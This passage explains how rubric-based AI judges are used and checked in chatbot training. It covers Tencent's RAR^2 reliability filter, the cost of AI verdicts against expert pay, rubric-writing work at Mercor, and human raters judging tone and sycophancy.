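One judge can also contradict itself. *RAR^2* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, trained chatbots on the HealthBench rubrics and had the AI judge repeat its verdicts on each answer. The verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of the criteria. The method averages the repeated verdicts and keeps a criterion only if it is sufficiently likely that the average has a reliability of at least 0.5, meaning that the differences between answers are at least as large as the remaining noise. It estimates this reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula, using repeated verdicts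 from one judge in place of ratings from several people. Averaging five verdicts raises a reliability of 0.3 to 0.68, but a reliability of 0.1 only to 0.36. Compared with averaging the verdicts on every criterion, the method raised a small chatbot's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7% and a larger one's from 69.7% to 74.3%.

Stability alone isn't enough. *RAR^2* also found that when the judge always chose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more stable but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

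### What people still did in late 2026

Han and Kim paid $237 for nearly 130,000 AI verdicts, about a fifth of a cent each. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were offering a civil rights lawyer up to $400 an hour for AI training work. An hour at that rate costs as much as about 220,000 AI verdicts, so it makes sense to have the lawyer write the criteria and an AI apply them.

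*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes this kind of work at Mercor. On one project, hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers checked the result. One writer, a former journalist, lost the work when the project stopped two days after she joined. On her next project, which was closer to traditional rating, she judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users.

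People also test and correct the AI judges. Google's specialists tested their rubrics on sample conversations and rewrote the parts they found ambiguous or disagreed about. Tencent and Scale AI relied on physicians' criteria for health questions and compared their AI judges' verdicts with those of experts.

Raters also still spend time judging tone and values. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily, whose work Cox described in September 2026, were judging warmth and sycophancy in replies to real users. Tencent's automatic filter also leaves room for decisions about values, because developers can protect a criterion from removal "for normative reasons". A developer might keep a rule against encouraging self-harm, for example, even if the AI judge applies it inconsistently, because the judge's reliability doesn't determine whether the rule is worth keeping.
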